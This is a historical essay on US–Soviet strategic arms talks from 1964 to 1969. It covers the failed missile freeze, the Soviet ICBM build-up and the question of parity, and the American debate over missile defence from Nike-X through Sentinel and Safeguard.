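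The agencies also disagreed about how much to trust their own photographs. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency considered American intelligence on these weapons excellent and was more willing to rely on it than the CIA or the Defense Department was. The Committee of Principals also worried that explaining the role of intelligence would endanger its sources, so it put that discussion in a classified annex for the White House. The delegation in Geneva never specified how many inspections it wanted, partly to keep room for bargaining and partly because the agencies had not agreed on a number.

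### Moscow's refusal

The Soviet delegation objected, among other things, that the freeze would allow the multilateral force, a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, which Washington was planning and in which West Germans would serve. The objection had some basis, because American officials expected the negotiations to take three or four years, by which time the fleet might exist. The delegation also asked why the freeze left out tactical missiles. On 28 July the British minister Peter Thomas told the House of Commons that the Americans had given more details on 9 July, without result, "because the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard 1964).

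The American delegation presented its full verification scheme in August. The scheme no longer included checks on the stock of existing weapons, which had been a sticking point in earlier talks, but the Soviets still thought it involved too much inspection. In March, during an exchange about inspecting closed plants, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had said that his government's traditional policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. A freeze removed no weapons, so under that policy it did not justify inspection. Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet delegate, hinted in private that something might be possible if the Americans dropped inspection, but he made no counter-proposal.

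The ACDA history and Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, also explain the refusal by noting that the Soviet Union was behind and a freeze would have preserved American superiority. In 1964 the United States had more than 800 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's 200 or so, more than 400 SLBMs to about 120, and 630 long-range bombers to about 190, according to counts later published by the Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Many of the Soviet missiles were on exposed sites or in submarines that had to come close to the American coast. The freeze would have prevented the Soviet Union from replacing them with a force more likely to survive an attack, although Schelling and Halperin had presented such a force as a condition of safety.

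This explanation rests mostly on American documents, and some of what Khrushchev said does not fit it. At the test-ban talks in Moscow in July 1963, he had claimed that the Soviet Union had enough missiles and suggested freezing or reducing military budgets. The Americans were not interested. A budget freeze, however, would have let him move money from soldiers to missiles, as he had tried to do in 1960, so it was not an offer to accept the existing balance. His successors, who removed him in October 1964, went on to build missiles on a large scale.

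American officials understood the value of locking in a lead. Along with the freeze, they proposed that both countries stop producing fissionable material for weapons. Moscow replied that this might reveal the size of its stockpile, which was much smaller than the American one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the gap would narrow after 1965 and that a cutoff might eventually no longer suit the United States. Soviet officials presumably also judged the missile freeze by whether it suited their own country.

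### How much verification explains

The difficulty of verification largely explains the deadlock before 1960, when nobody could count Soviet missiles without going to look for them. It then became less important faster than the negotiations suggest. By 1964 the United States could have checked a ban on new silos reasonably well from orbit, and the Soviet Union had stopped objecting to satellites. Yet Washington also asked for a freeze on production and quality, which satellites could not check. It had some reason for caution. In April 1964 Johnson, Khrushchev and the British prime minister announced cuts in the production of fissionable material, with no provision for inspection, and ACDA later doubted that the Soviet Union had kept its promise to stop building two large plutonium reactors.

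In January 1967, the Joint Chiefs still had serious reservations about a new draft position and wrote to McNamara about the many complexities of earlier freeze proposals (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*). Some of the delay after 1960 therefore came from officials who had satellite photographs but did not want to depend on them. The 1972 agreements used no on-site inspectors. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the United States and the Soviet Union verified some of their treaties with only satellites and presumably spies, and later tried out inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones.

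Nobody offered Moscow a freeze on launchers in 1964 with satellites as the only check, but it would probably have refused one. Such an offer would have met Tsarapkin's complaint about inspection but left the Soviet Union with a quarter as many ICBMs as the United States. The satellite photographs that convinced Washington it could count Soviet missiles also showed how far ahead the United States was, which made the position more awkward. In 1966 Johnson renewed his offer of a freeze and held out the prospect of significant reductions if it made progress, according to the text kept by the American Presidency Project. By then the Soviet Union was digging silos quickly, so each year it waited would leave it better placed under a freeze.

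## The Soviet missile build-up and the meaning of parity, 1961–1969

At the end of 1965 the Soviet Union had 225 ICBMs, about a quarter as many as the United States. Four years later it had 1,053, one fewer than the United States. If the lack of parity explains the delay, Moscow should have agreed to talk once it had caught up. How well this explanation fits depends on how one measures parity.

The table gives both countries' forces at the end of each year. It includes missiles under repair but leaves out spare missiles and test launchers. A cluster of warheads that falls on one target is counted as a single warhead.

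| End of year | US ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | US SLBMs | Soviet SLBMs | US bombers | Soviet bombers | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 12 | 4 | 32 | 30 | 1,515 | 104 | 3,127 | 354 |
| 1961 | 57 | 10 | 80 | 57 | 1,395 | 120 | 3,153 | 423 |
| 1962 | 203 | 30 | 144 | 72 | 1,306 | 133 | 3,451 | 481 |
| 1963 | 597 | 80 | 160 | 72 | 1,055 | 150 | 4,050 | 589 |
| 1964 | 907 | 180 | 320 | 72 | 785 | 173 | 4,654 | 771 |
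| 1965 | 854 | 225 | 384 | 75 | 650 | 163 | 4,703 | 829 |
| 1966 | 1,004 | 333 | 560 | 78 | 575 | 159 | 5,040 | 954 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 701 | 656 | 87 | 558 | 159 | 5,330 | 1,349 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 909 | 656 | 138 | 481 | 159 | 5,221 | 1,605 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,053 | 656 | 221 | 399 | 157 | 4,986 | 1,815 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,361 | 656 | 317 | 390 | 157 | 5,239 | 2,216 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 1,511 | 656 | 407 | 377 | 157 | 6,340 | 2,441 |
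| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,547 | 656 | 503 | 457 | 157 | 7,873 | 2,573 |

The Soviet columns are based on American intelligence. In a later edition of this count, *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, Norris and Cochran (1997) raised the 1968 Soviet warhead total to 1,713 and lowered the 1972 total to 2,550. The Institute for Strategic Studies also gave somewhat different numbers for 1964.

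### Why the United States stopped at 1,054

The United States built its missiles first and quickly. It had 12 ICBMs at the end of 1960 and 907 four years later. The total then dipped because the Air Force retired its earliest missiles, Atlas and Titan I, and rose again as it deployed more Minuteman missiles. The thousandth Minuteman entered service in April 1967. Together with 54 larger Titan II missiles, this brought the total to 1,054 ICBMs, and the United States still had that number when Nixon signed the Interim Agreement.

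McNamara judged the American force by the damage it could still inflict after a Soviet first strike. In a draft memorandum to Johnson of 2 December 1966, *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (Department of Defense, 1966), he gave the example of killing roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry, and he told the president that the United States could already do this. The threshold was a matter of judgement, and *The Decline of Arms Control*, an undergraduate thesis by Pietrzyk (1986), puts it at 25 per cent of the population. Another hundred silos would add little to a force that already met the test, since the first warheads to arrive would fall on the largest cities and each later one would destroy less.

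McNamara also doubted that Moscow wanted to match the American force, and told an interviewer in April 1965 that he saw no sign of it. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) later listed this remark among examples of American misjudgement. By the end of 1966 McNamara knew that the Soviet Union was building silos faster than his analysts had forecast, and newspapers were reporting it. *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace* (1966) reported on 7 December that he nevertheless planned to proceed with the programme he had announced in January.

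McNamara relied on better missiles instead of more silos. The previous year's budget had already paid for the three-warhead Minuteman III and for faster work on Poseidon, a new submarine missile. It had also paid for a new Minuteman II re-entry vehicle, the casing that carries a warhead down through the atmosphere. He expected the new vehicle to destroy a hardened target nine times in ten, compared with five times in ten for the existing one. *FY1969 McNamara Budget Document* (2009), an online copy of a declassified memorandum, records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to the size of the Minuteman force but recommended a different re-entry vehicle for it.

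Washington froze the number of its missile silos without an agreement, three years after Moscow had refused to negotiate a freeze. Soviet planners now had a fixed number to reach, in the weapons that satellites could count most easily.

### What American analysts expected

American forecasts of the Soviet force were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The last column of the table below gives the Soviet totals at the year-ends just before and just after the date each forecast was for.

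| Forecast made | For | ICBMs forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | mid-1961 | 50–200 | 4, then 10 |
| 1960 | mid-1963 | 200–700 | 30, then 80 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | 30, then 80 |
| February 1962 | mid-1967 | 350–650 | 333, then 701 |
| November 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,053, then 1,361 |
| October 1966 | mid-1968 | 723–813 | 701, then 909 |
| October 1966 | mid-1971 | 800–1,100 | 1,361, then 1,511 |

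The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) shows how much the agencies' forecasts differed in 1960, during the supposed missile gap. The Army and Navy gave the lowest figures, the Air Force gave the highest, and the CIA expected 150 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. Satellite photographs then led the agencies to lower their estimates. The forecast of September 1961, in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), was only somewhat higher than the later count.

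After that, the analysts usually underestimated the Soviet build-up. A 1964 *National Intelligence Estimate*, since published by the Office of the Historian, projected "some hundreds of launchers" by the end of the decade, but by then the Soviet Union had more than a thousand.

McNamara's memorandum came close to the real total of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1968. It forecast 130 to 140 SS-9s, a very large new missile, and 320 to 400 of the smaller SS-11. Those two types add up to 540 at most, but the memorandum also listed 273 other missiles, mostly older types and including some on test ranges, which brought the forecast to between 723 and 813. For mid-1971, the memorandum's highest figure was at least 250 ICBMs too low.

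Short-range forecasts were more accurate because satellites could photograph silos under construction. A Soviet silo took about a year and a half to build, so in late 1966 analysts could already see most of the launchers that would be working in mid-1968. Wohlstetter found that American forecasts of ICBMs already under construction were on average only 3 per cent too low. To forecast further ahead, analysts had to guess what Soviet leaders would decide.

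Wohlstetter checked 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber forces in the annual statements of American defense secretaries from 1962 to 1971. The middle of the predicted range exceeded the actual number only twice, and the top of the range reached it only nine times. He thought that Americans had projected their own reasoning onto Moscow, assuming that the Soviet Union would not want many more than the couple of hundred missiles that could destroy American cities. Wohlstetter was arguing against the belief that exaggerated fears in Washington drove the arms race, and the period he studied begins just after those fears were most exaggerated. The ICBM figures for the years he studied support his argument.

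### Why the Soviet Union kept building

The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II* dates the Soviet build-up from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States, with superior strategic forces and superior forces around Cuba, compelled Khrushchev to back down, and the Soviet Union then began a concerted effort to catch up. Kieninger records that Nixon remembered the American advantage in the crisis as ten to one. By the count above, it was about seven to one in both ICBMs and warheads at the end of 1962.

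The crisis probably strengthened a decision that was already taking shape. A *National Intelligence Estimate* from October 1963, published by the Office of the Historian, described 1962 as a year of reappraisal in Moscow. The Soviet Union had interrupted construction of new ICBM sites, apparently for technical reasons, and had cut back the troublesome SS-8 missile. By 1964 it was flight-testing the SS-9. A missile of that size takes years to design, so work on it had very probably begun before the crisis.

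The big increase in Soviet missile numbers came in 1966 and 1967, after Khrushchev's fall. But in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Strategic Attack Forces* (1968), the American intelligence agencies traced the build-up to his decisions and concluded that his successors had mostly followed the programmes they inherited. The agencies believed Soviet leaders had set their goals when American superiority put them at a political and psychological disadvantage.

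The Soviets were also far behind, partly because of earlier choices. From 1945 to the early 1960s they spent more on air defences than on strategic offensive forces, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). McNamara thought most of this money was wasted, because American commanders expected about 85 per cent of their bombers to get through. The Soviets had also armed themselves against Europe first. In 1968 they had about 700 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which threatened America's allies but could not reach the United States.

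The Soviet Union added 828 ICBMs between the end of 1965 and the end of 1969, and 600 of them were SS-11s. McNamara's memorandum described the SS-11 as simple, cheap and too inaccurate to be much use against Minuteman silos, and therefore as essentially a weapon for retaliation against cities. A government that mainly wanted to be sure it could strike back would have bought a force like this. The SS-9 fits that purpose less well. Its warhead was many times more powerful than the SS-11's, and the Soviet Union had 204 SS-9s by the end of 1969.

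The Soviet Union kept building ICBMs after it matched the American number, reaching 1,361 by the end of 1970 and 1,547 two years later. The extra silos may have been meant to offset its shortage of submarines and bombers, or the programme may simply have continued through inertia.

### Three meanings of parity

"Parity" has meant equal numbers, comparable overall strength, or the ability of both countries to retaliate. The Soviet Union reached these conditions at different times.

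When the Soviet Union reached numerical parity with the United States depends on what is counted. It drew level in ICBMs at the end of 1969, and in the combined total of ICBMs, SLBMs and bombers around the end of 1971. The United States kept its lead in warheads throughout these years. That lead narrowed from nearly nine to one in 1960 to less than two and a half to one in 1970, then widened to three to one by 1972 as the United States put multiple warheads on its missiles.

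Rough parity means comparable overall strength, so assessing it requires judging how far one country's advantages offset the other's. American officials expected the Soviet Union to pass the United States in total explosive power in 1968 or 1969 because its missiles were larger. The United States kept more warheads, submarines and bombers. Pavel Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, dates strategic parity largely to the 1970s and adds that the United States still had more warheads and forces better able to survive an attack.

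The OSD Historical Office defines parity as assured retaliation on both sides, which does not require equality of any kind. Wohlstetter had made the underlying point in 1959 in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine), where he criticised people who saw the competition as "a problem in matching striking forces".

The Nixon administration's official standard, "sufficiency", combined this idea with a comparison of the two forces. Pietrzyk lists four requirements: the United States should be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, give the Soviet Union no incentive to strike first in a crisis, prevent the Soviet Union from gaining the ability to do considerably more damage to American cities and industry than its own would suffer, and be able to defend itself against small or accidental attacks. A country could meet the first requirement with far fewer missiles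 than its rival and still fail the third.

An illustrative calculation separates numbers from the ability to retaliate. Suppose that a country needs 200 warheads to reach their targets after a first strike, and that each of its missiles carries one. If it has *N* missiles, a fraction *s* of them survive the attack, and a fraction *r* of the survivors work, then

*N* × *s* × *r* = 200.

Suppose a country needs 200 working missiles to retaliate after an attack, and seven in ten of its missiles work. If its missiles are in silos and three in ten survive the attack, it needs 200 ÷ (0.3 × 0.7), or about 950 missiles. If they are on submarines and nine in ten survive, it needs 200 ÷ (0.9 × 0.7), or about 320. Two countries could therefore be equally able to retaliate even if one had three times as many missiles as the other.

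The number of silo-based missiles the defender needs depends heavily on how many survive, which in turn depends on the attacker. If every silo faces one working warhead with an even chance of destroying it, half the silos survive and the defender needs about 570 missiles. With McNamara's improved re-entry vehicle, which was supposed to succeed nine times in ten, a tenth survive and the requirement rises to nearly 2,900. A better American warhead could offset several years of Soviet silo construction without changing the number of Soviet missiles.

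Neither government could know what share of Soviet missiles would survive. Counting ICBMs alone, the Soviet Union would have reached the required 950 during 1969 if three in ten survived. If five in ten survived, it would have needed 570, which it would have reached in 1967. If two in ten survived, it would not have had enough until 1971.

The figure for submarines assumes that they are at sea. According to Norris and Cochran, the Soviet Union kept only 15 to 20 per cent of its missile submarines at sea at any time during the Cold War, and the United States 60 to 65 per cent. At 60 per cent, and with the same assumptions about survival and reliability, the 656 American SLBMs of 1968 would alone have delivered nearly 250 warheads. The 138 Soviet SLBMs would have delivered at most 17. Another 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet submarines were ready to fire from the dockside, but a surprise attack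 would probably have destroyed them there.

### Parity and the date of the talks

The Soviet government refused the freeze in 1964, and in 1967 its premier, Alexei Kosygin, would still not set a date for talks. In June 1968 the government agreed to negotiate. The table gives Soviet forces as a percentage of American forces at the end of those three years, of 1969, when the talks opened, and of 1972, when the two leaders signed the agreements.

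| End of year | Soviet position | ICBMs | All launchers and bombers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | refused a freeze | 20 | 21 | 17 |
| 1967 | set no date | 67 | 42 | 25 |
| 1968 | agreed to talk | 86 | 55 | 31 |
| 1969 | opened the talks | 100 | 68 | 36 |
| 1972 | signed | 147 | 102 | 33 |

The parity explanation fits 1964 under any of the three meanings of parity, including assured retaliation. The Strategy Bridge concludes that the Soviet Union lacked a force able to survive a large surprise attack until at least the mid-1960s.

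Parity fits 1968 less well. When the Soviet Union agreed to talk, it had about three-quarters as many ICBMs as the United States, about half as many launchers and bombers in all, and less than a third as many warheads. The numbers were not equal, and few people would have called the two forces comparable overall. The Soviet Union was much closer to assured retaliation, and by October 1968 the American agencies credited it with "a large assured destruction capability".

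Soviet leaders also knew how many ICBMs they had under construction. By June 1968 the Soviet Union had started work on most of the ICBMs that were ready at the end of 1969. A freeze at that point on the terms of the Interim Agreement, which let each side finish the silos it had begun, would therefore have given it as many ICBMs as the United States. A similar freeze in the summer of 1967 would have given it only about 900.

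A script by an American broadcaster from the time, now published as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), argued that the Soviet general staff would never have approved the coming negotiations unless it was sure that it could "deal from a position of strength". The intelligence agencies were more careful about motives in their estimate of October 1968. They thought economic pressure was almost certainly among the main reasons for the Soviet decision to negotiate. Strategic weapons took about half of Soviet military spending and absorbed scarce high-quality resources that the civilian economy also needed.

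The strategic reasons in the estimate concern the future more than the current balance. The agencies noted that Soviet leaders were in their most favourable position since the Second World War, but faced American programmes that threatened to erode it: Poseidon, Minuteman III and a missile defence. Keeping up would require a long and expensive effort, and the end of the war in Vietnam might free American money for more weapons. An agreement could preserve what the Soviet Union had gained. This was an American reading of Soviet motives, written without access to the Politburo's papers, but it would explain why the Soviet government agreed to talk before it had caught up.

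Parity explains less about Washington's willingness to negotiate. Johnson had offered a freeze when the United States was far ahead, so the Americans were willing to negotiate before parity. The OSD Historical Office, however, attributes the Nixon administration's decision to enter the talks to the arrival of parity, meaning that each country could retaliate. Nixon regretted the loss of American superiority, but by then Congress would not pay what it would have cost to regain it.

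In June 1972, according to Kieninger, Alexander Haig defended the Interim Agreement in a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Haig, the deputy to Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, cited the American lead in warheads, putting the American missile force at about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet force at 3,700. His Soviet figure is higher than the one in the count above, but it still left the United States about 2,200 warheads ahead.

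## The American argument over missile defence, 1961–1969

In late 1966 President Johnson could not easily postpone a decision on missile defence again. The Soviet Union was building a defence around Moscow. Congress had voted about $168 million to prepare an American system for production, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to start deploying it. McNamara advised Johnson to leave American cities undefended against Soviet missiles and to propose talks on limiting missile defences.

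### From Nike-Zeus to Nike-X

The US Army had begun work in 1955 on Nike-Zeus, its first system against ballistic missiles. A Zeus missile would destroy an incoming warhead with a nuclear explosion. This made up for imprecise guidance, since the missile only had to come near a target moving at several kilometres a second.

McNamara explained why Zeus would have failed in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* of December 1966. Its radars turned mechanically and could follow few targets at once. The missile was slow, so the Army had to launch it while the target was still in space, where there is no air to slow a light balloon and it travels just as a heavy warhead does. The radar could not tell them apart. The Army planned to fire three Zeus missiles at each ICBM, so a battery of 50 would have been empty after 16 targets. In 1959 it asked for 120 such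 batteries, costing $13 to $14 billion, but Eisenhower refused to go beyond testing. In April 1961, soon after McNamara took office, the Pentagon's *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* called the prospect of protecting cities from a mass Soviet attack "bleak".

Nike-X, which replaced Zeus in the early 1960s, used a new missile called Sprint that could climb 80,000 feet (about 24 kilometres) in ten seconds. Its crews could wait to fire until the attacking warheads and decoys were well inside the atmosphere, where air slows the decoys more than the warheads. New "phased-array" radars steered their beams electronically from a fixed antenna, about a million times faster than a turning antenna could, so one radar could follow many objects.

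Sprint could protect only a circle about 25 miles in radius. An attacker could explode warheads on the ground outside the circle and let the wind carry the fallout into the city. In 1965 the Pentagon therefore started developing Spartan, a larger missile meant to reach targets more than 400 nautical miles away, far above the atmosphere. Space has no air to carry a blast wave, so Spartan's warhead relied on X-rays. These were supposed to destroy an ordinary re-entry vehicle 10 to 100 miles from the explosion, and a hardened one five to ten miles from it. About a dozen batteries could give some protection to the whole country, and Sprints would attack whatever the Spartans missed.

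Because Spartan worked in space, it brought back the problem of decoys. It also depended on long-range radars, which nuclear explosions could black out. An explosion high in the atmosphere leaves a region that radar waves cannot penetrate. An attacker could create one by exploding a few warheads early, and the defenders' own interceptors could create one by accident. The effect is worse at the lower frequencies that long-range radars used, and raising the frequency made the radars more expensive. Nobody knew how many explosions would blind the American radars, because neither country had run many tests at those heights, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty now ruled out more.

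McNamara also doubted that programmers could foresee everything the computers would have to handle in a battle. By the time he wrote to Johnson, Sprint's tests had produced one success, two partial successes and three failures, and Spartan was still being designed.

### The saturation arithmetic

An attacker could overwhelm even a system that worked as designed. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker launches 100 missiles with one warhead each, and the defender has 100 interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. If the defender fires one interceptor at each warhead, it will destroy 70 on average and 30 will get through. If each missile carries three warheads instead, the interceptors will still destroy 70 on average, but 230 will get through.

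To bring the number of warheads getting through back down to 30, the defenders would need nearly 600 interceptors, enough to fire two at almost every warhead. Each interceptor misses 30 percent of the time, so two both miss 9 percent of the time. The defenders would need these extra interceptors even though the attacker had built no more missiles. Decoys have a similar effect. If each of the 100 missiles carried one warhead and two decoys that radar could not distinguish from it, defenders with 100 interceptors would fire about two-thirds of them at decoys, and about 77 of the 100 warheads would get through.

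Small attacks are much easier to stop. Against 25 warheads, defenders with 100 interceptors could fire four at each, and fewer than one warhead in a hundred would survive all four. But this calculation assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. If an explosion blinded the radar, every interceptor relying on that radar would become useless at once.

### What it would cost to offset a defence

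McNamara gave Johnson estimates for two versions of Nike-X. The lighter one, which the Joint Chiefs wanted, would defend the 25 largest cities with Sprint and cost $9.9 billion. The heavier one would defend 50 cities and cost $19.4 billion. Both included Spartan cover for the whole country. Without either, a Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill about 100 million Americans. If the Soviet Union did not respond, the lighter version would cut deaths to 15 million and the heavier to 10 million. The Soviet Union could raise deaths again to 90 million by adding 200 mobile missiles against the lighter version, or to 75 million by adding 650 against the heavier.

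McNamara's staff also worked out what the response would cost the Soviet Union. The cost depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill in retaliation to deter an American attack.

| American deaths needed for deterrence | Soviet cost per dollar of American defence |
|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 |
| 33 million | $0.50 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $1.25 |
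| 66 million | $1.67 |

These figures do not show that offence was always cheaper than defence. If Soviet planners had applied McNamara's test, the death of 20 to 30 per cent of the enemy's population, they would have needed to threaten roughly 40 to 60 million Americans. Maintaining that threat would have cost them about as much as the defence cost the United States, or somewhat more. McNamara warned that the American defence would probably cost 50 to 100 per cent more than estimated, which would shift the ratio back in Moscow's favour. He expected a defence against the Soviet Union to cost about $40 billion over ten years once the cities left out had demanded protection too.

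His case therefore rested mainly on Soviet determination to respond. *U.S. Nuclear Power*, a March 1967 newspaper report in Papers Past, says he told senators that the country could afford the $40 billion but that the Soviets "would take action to offset it".

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that a full defence might save 50 to 80 million lives in an all-out war, according to Time's *The ABM*. His estimate assumed a weak Soviet response. McNamara expected a stronger one, but even then, by his own figures, the heavier system would save 25 million people in a Soviet first strike if it worked well. He told Johnson that the damage "would not be reduced in any meaningful sense". Someone who thought deterrence might fail could reasonably disagree. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1967) made a related objection, that American policy presupposed a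 hostile government would act rationally.

### McNamara's speech of September 1967

In January 1967 Johnson consulted his present and former science advisers. According to *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967* (1967), George Kistiakowsky, who had advised Eisenhower, said that building a defence amounted to preparing for nuclear war. Another adviser also opposed a heavy system, but thought that a commitment to a small first step might help in negotiations with Moscow. In March Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, told the allies that Washington had proposed talks before deciding whether to deploy (Cleveland (1967), in *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967*). At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June, McNamara tried and failed to persuade Kosygin that defences would feed the arms race.

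China tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967. According to *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010), Johnson feared that the Republicans would accuse him in the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM gap", and he pushed McNamara towards a compromise. McNamara had already told Johnson that a light system against China might be worth its cost. By August, McNamara was drafting a speech to announce such a system, as reported in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (Rostow, 1967).

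McNamara gave the speech in San Francisco on 18 September. He spent nearly three-quarters of it on the Soviet Union, according to Gwertzman's Washington Star report, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (1967). He said an enemy could defeat any feasible defence by sending more warheads or dummies than it had interceptors. He argued that a heavy American system would therefore push Moscow to build more missiles. He described a general "action-reaction phenomenon", in which a build-up by either country necessarily triggered a response from the other. He then announced a $5 billion "thin" system against China, and warned of strong pressure to expand it.

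Michael Krepon, an arms-control analyst, calls McNamara's speech "deeply conflicted" in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). McNamara's word "necessarily" was too strong, since the Soviet Union went on digging silos after the United States stopped. His argument about defences was stronger, because his own department was already developing MIRVs, partly as a hedge against a large Soviet missile defence.

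L. Mendel Rivers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, hoped the decision had not come too late. Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, predicted that the thin system would "be thick before long". Later that autumn the Pentagon named it Sentinel (LBJ Library, 2025).

Two physicists soon challenged the claim that Sentinel could stop even a Chinese attack. Richard Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and Hans Bethe had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In *Scientific American* in March 1968, they argued that any country that could build an ICBM could also build cheap devices to get its warheads past the defence, and that China could have such devices by the time Sentinel was ready. An attacker could scatter metal-coated balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them, release clouds of fine wire that reflect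 radar, or explode a warhead early to black out the defence's radar. Garwin and Bethe also feared that Soviet planners would prepare for what the system might become.

Sentinel's supporters could answer that China's first missiles would be crude and that the United States could improve the defence as those missiles got better. McNamara had expected modest additions to the system to keep the damage low well beyond 1985. The article nevertheless brought to the general public a technical argument that officials and their advisers had mostly conducted among themselves.

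### The case for Safeguard

The Army's choice of sites did more to turn the public against Sentinel. Ten of the 15 areas it picked were major cities. Residents worried that an interceptor might explode by accident, and critics called the bases "megaton magnets" because they would draw Soviet warheads. On 24 June 1968 the Senate had refused by 52 votes to 34 to delay the programme's funding for a year, according to *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. By the following winter the protests had reached Congress, and on 6 February 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, halted the programme. Kissinger later wrote that the halt was meant "to pull the teeth of public criticism".

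On 14 March Nixon announced a replacement, Safeguard. It used the same missiles and radars as Sentinel but put most of them far from cities. Construction would begin at two Minuteman fields, in Montana and North Dakota, and the full system would have up to 12 sites.

Nixon's main argument for Safeguard was that it would protect missile silos. A silo is easier to defend than a city because it can survive a near miss, and because the defenders can sacrifice most of their silos to save the rest, which no government could do with its cities. Suppose 300 warheads attack 100 silos, three to each, and the defenders have 100 of the interceptors described above. If they spread the interceptors evenly, at least two warheads reach every silo and probably no silo survives. If they defend only 16 silos and fire two interceptors at each approaching warhead, about 12 silos survive. Protecting silos also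 left Soviet missiles able to retaliate against American cities, so Moscow had less reason to respond.

In 1966 McNamara estimated that, under the strongest Soviet threat then forecast, 470 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack without a light defence and 730 with one. Spinardi found much gloomier assessments in the Nixon archives. In early 1970 Kissinger told Nixon that, according to an Army analysis, the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles in an all-out attack. That April Bell Laboratories, the prime contractor, told the administration that it expected the system to contribute very little. Each site depended on a single large radar, so destroying it would disable the whole site.

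The administration also promised protection against a small Chinese attack. McNamara estimated that 25 Chinese missiles would kill five million Americans without a defence and none with one, and that 75 missiles would kill ten million without a defence and one million with one. If these estimates were roughly right, the system offered a large benefit for a few billion dollars, although this depended on China not using decoys. China did not deploy missiles that could reach the whole United States until about 1980, later than expected.

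A thin defence could in principle stop a missile launched by accident, or counter a threat to fire one or two. Few critics denied that this would be useful, but McNamara had thought the benefit too small to justify the cost.

Finally, supporters wanted something to trade with the Soviet Union. In 1967 an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, told Time that "we were missing a card" and that the ABM decision supplied it. The Soviet Union already had a defence under construction, and Nixon and Kissinger did not want to give up the American one for nothing.

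Safeguard's supporters disagreed about its purpose, so Fulbright's suspicion had some basis. In March 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that some of them wanted only a limited defence, while others saw it as a first step towards protecting cities against the Soviet Union.

### The votes of August 1969

Congress had traditionally relied on government experts for advice about weapons, but in March 1969 its committees began to hear from outside scientists. Many of them had advised earlier presidents and opposed Safeguard. Kissinger sent a colleague a list of scientists who "probably favor the ABM", headed "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM".

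The Senate's main battle was over an amendment by John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, and Philip Hart, a Michigan Democrat, that would have allowed research on Safeguard but not deployment. According to the Congressional Record, Edmund Muskie, a Maine Democrat, supported it because he thought that a workable defence might come later and that building one too early would bring regrettable costs. Margaret Chase Smith, Maine's Republican senator, would not vote for any Safeguard money, even for research.

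According to Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*, Smith's own amendment to stop all spending on Safeguard failed badly on 6 August. Cooper and Hart's allies, fearing that they would lose without her vote, persuaded her to offer another that allowed research on other missile defences, and they backed it. The results below, including that of a final attempt by Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire, are from Voteview.

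| Date | What the amendment would have done | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Smith: stop Safeguard, including research | 11 | 89 |
| 6 August | Smith: stop Safeguard, allow research on other systems | 50 | 50 |
| 6 August | Cooper–Hart: allow research, forbid deployment | 49 | 51 |
| 7 August | McIntyre: allow research and some procurement, but no operational missiles | 27 | 70 |

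Vice-President Spiro Agnew voted against Smith's second amendment, making the result 50 to 51. The amendment would have failed without his vote, because a tie defeats an amendment. Some accounts, including Spinardi's, nevertheless treat his vote as decisive.

### Whether the argument delayed the talks

The argument probably brought the talks closer. The United States approached Moscow in early 1967 as a direct result of the deployment decision, because McNamara had recommended negotiation as an alternative to a large defence. Without that decision, Johnson would have had less reason to return so soon to a subject on which Moscow had rebuffed him in 1964.

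Three days after the Senate vote of June 1968, Gromyko announced that the Soviet Union was ready to discuss limits. Supporters of missile defence took this as proof that the threat to build had worked. Three days was too short for the vote to have prompted the decision, but Soviet leaders had known about Sentinel since the previous September, and American intelligence counted missile defence among the programmes that worried Soviet leaders.

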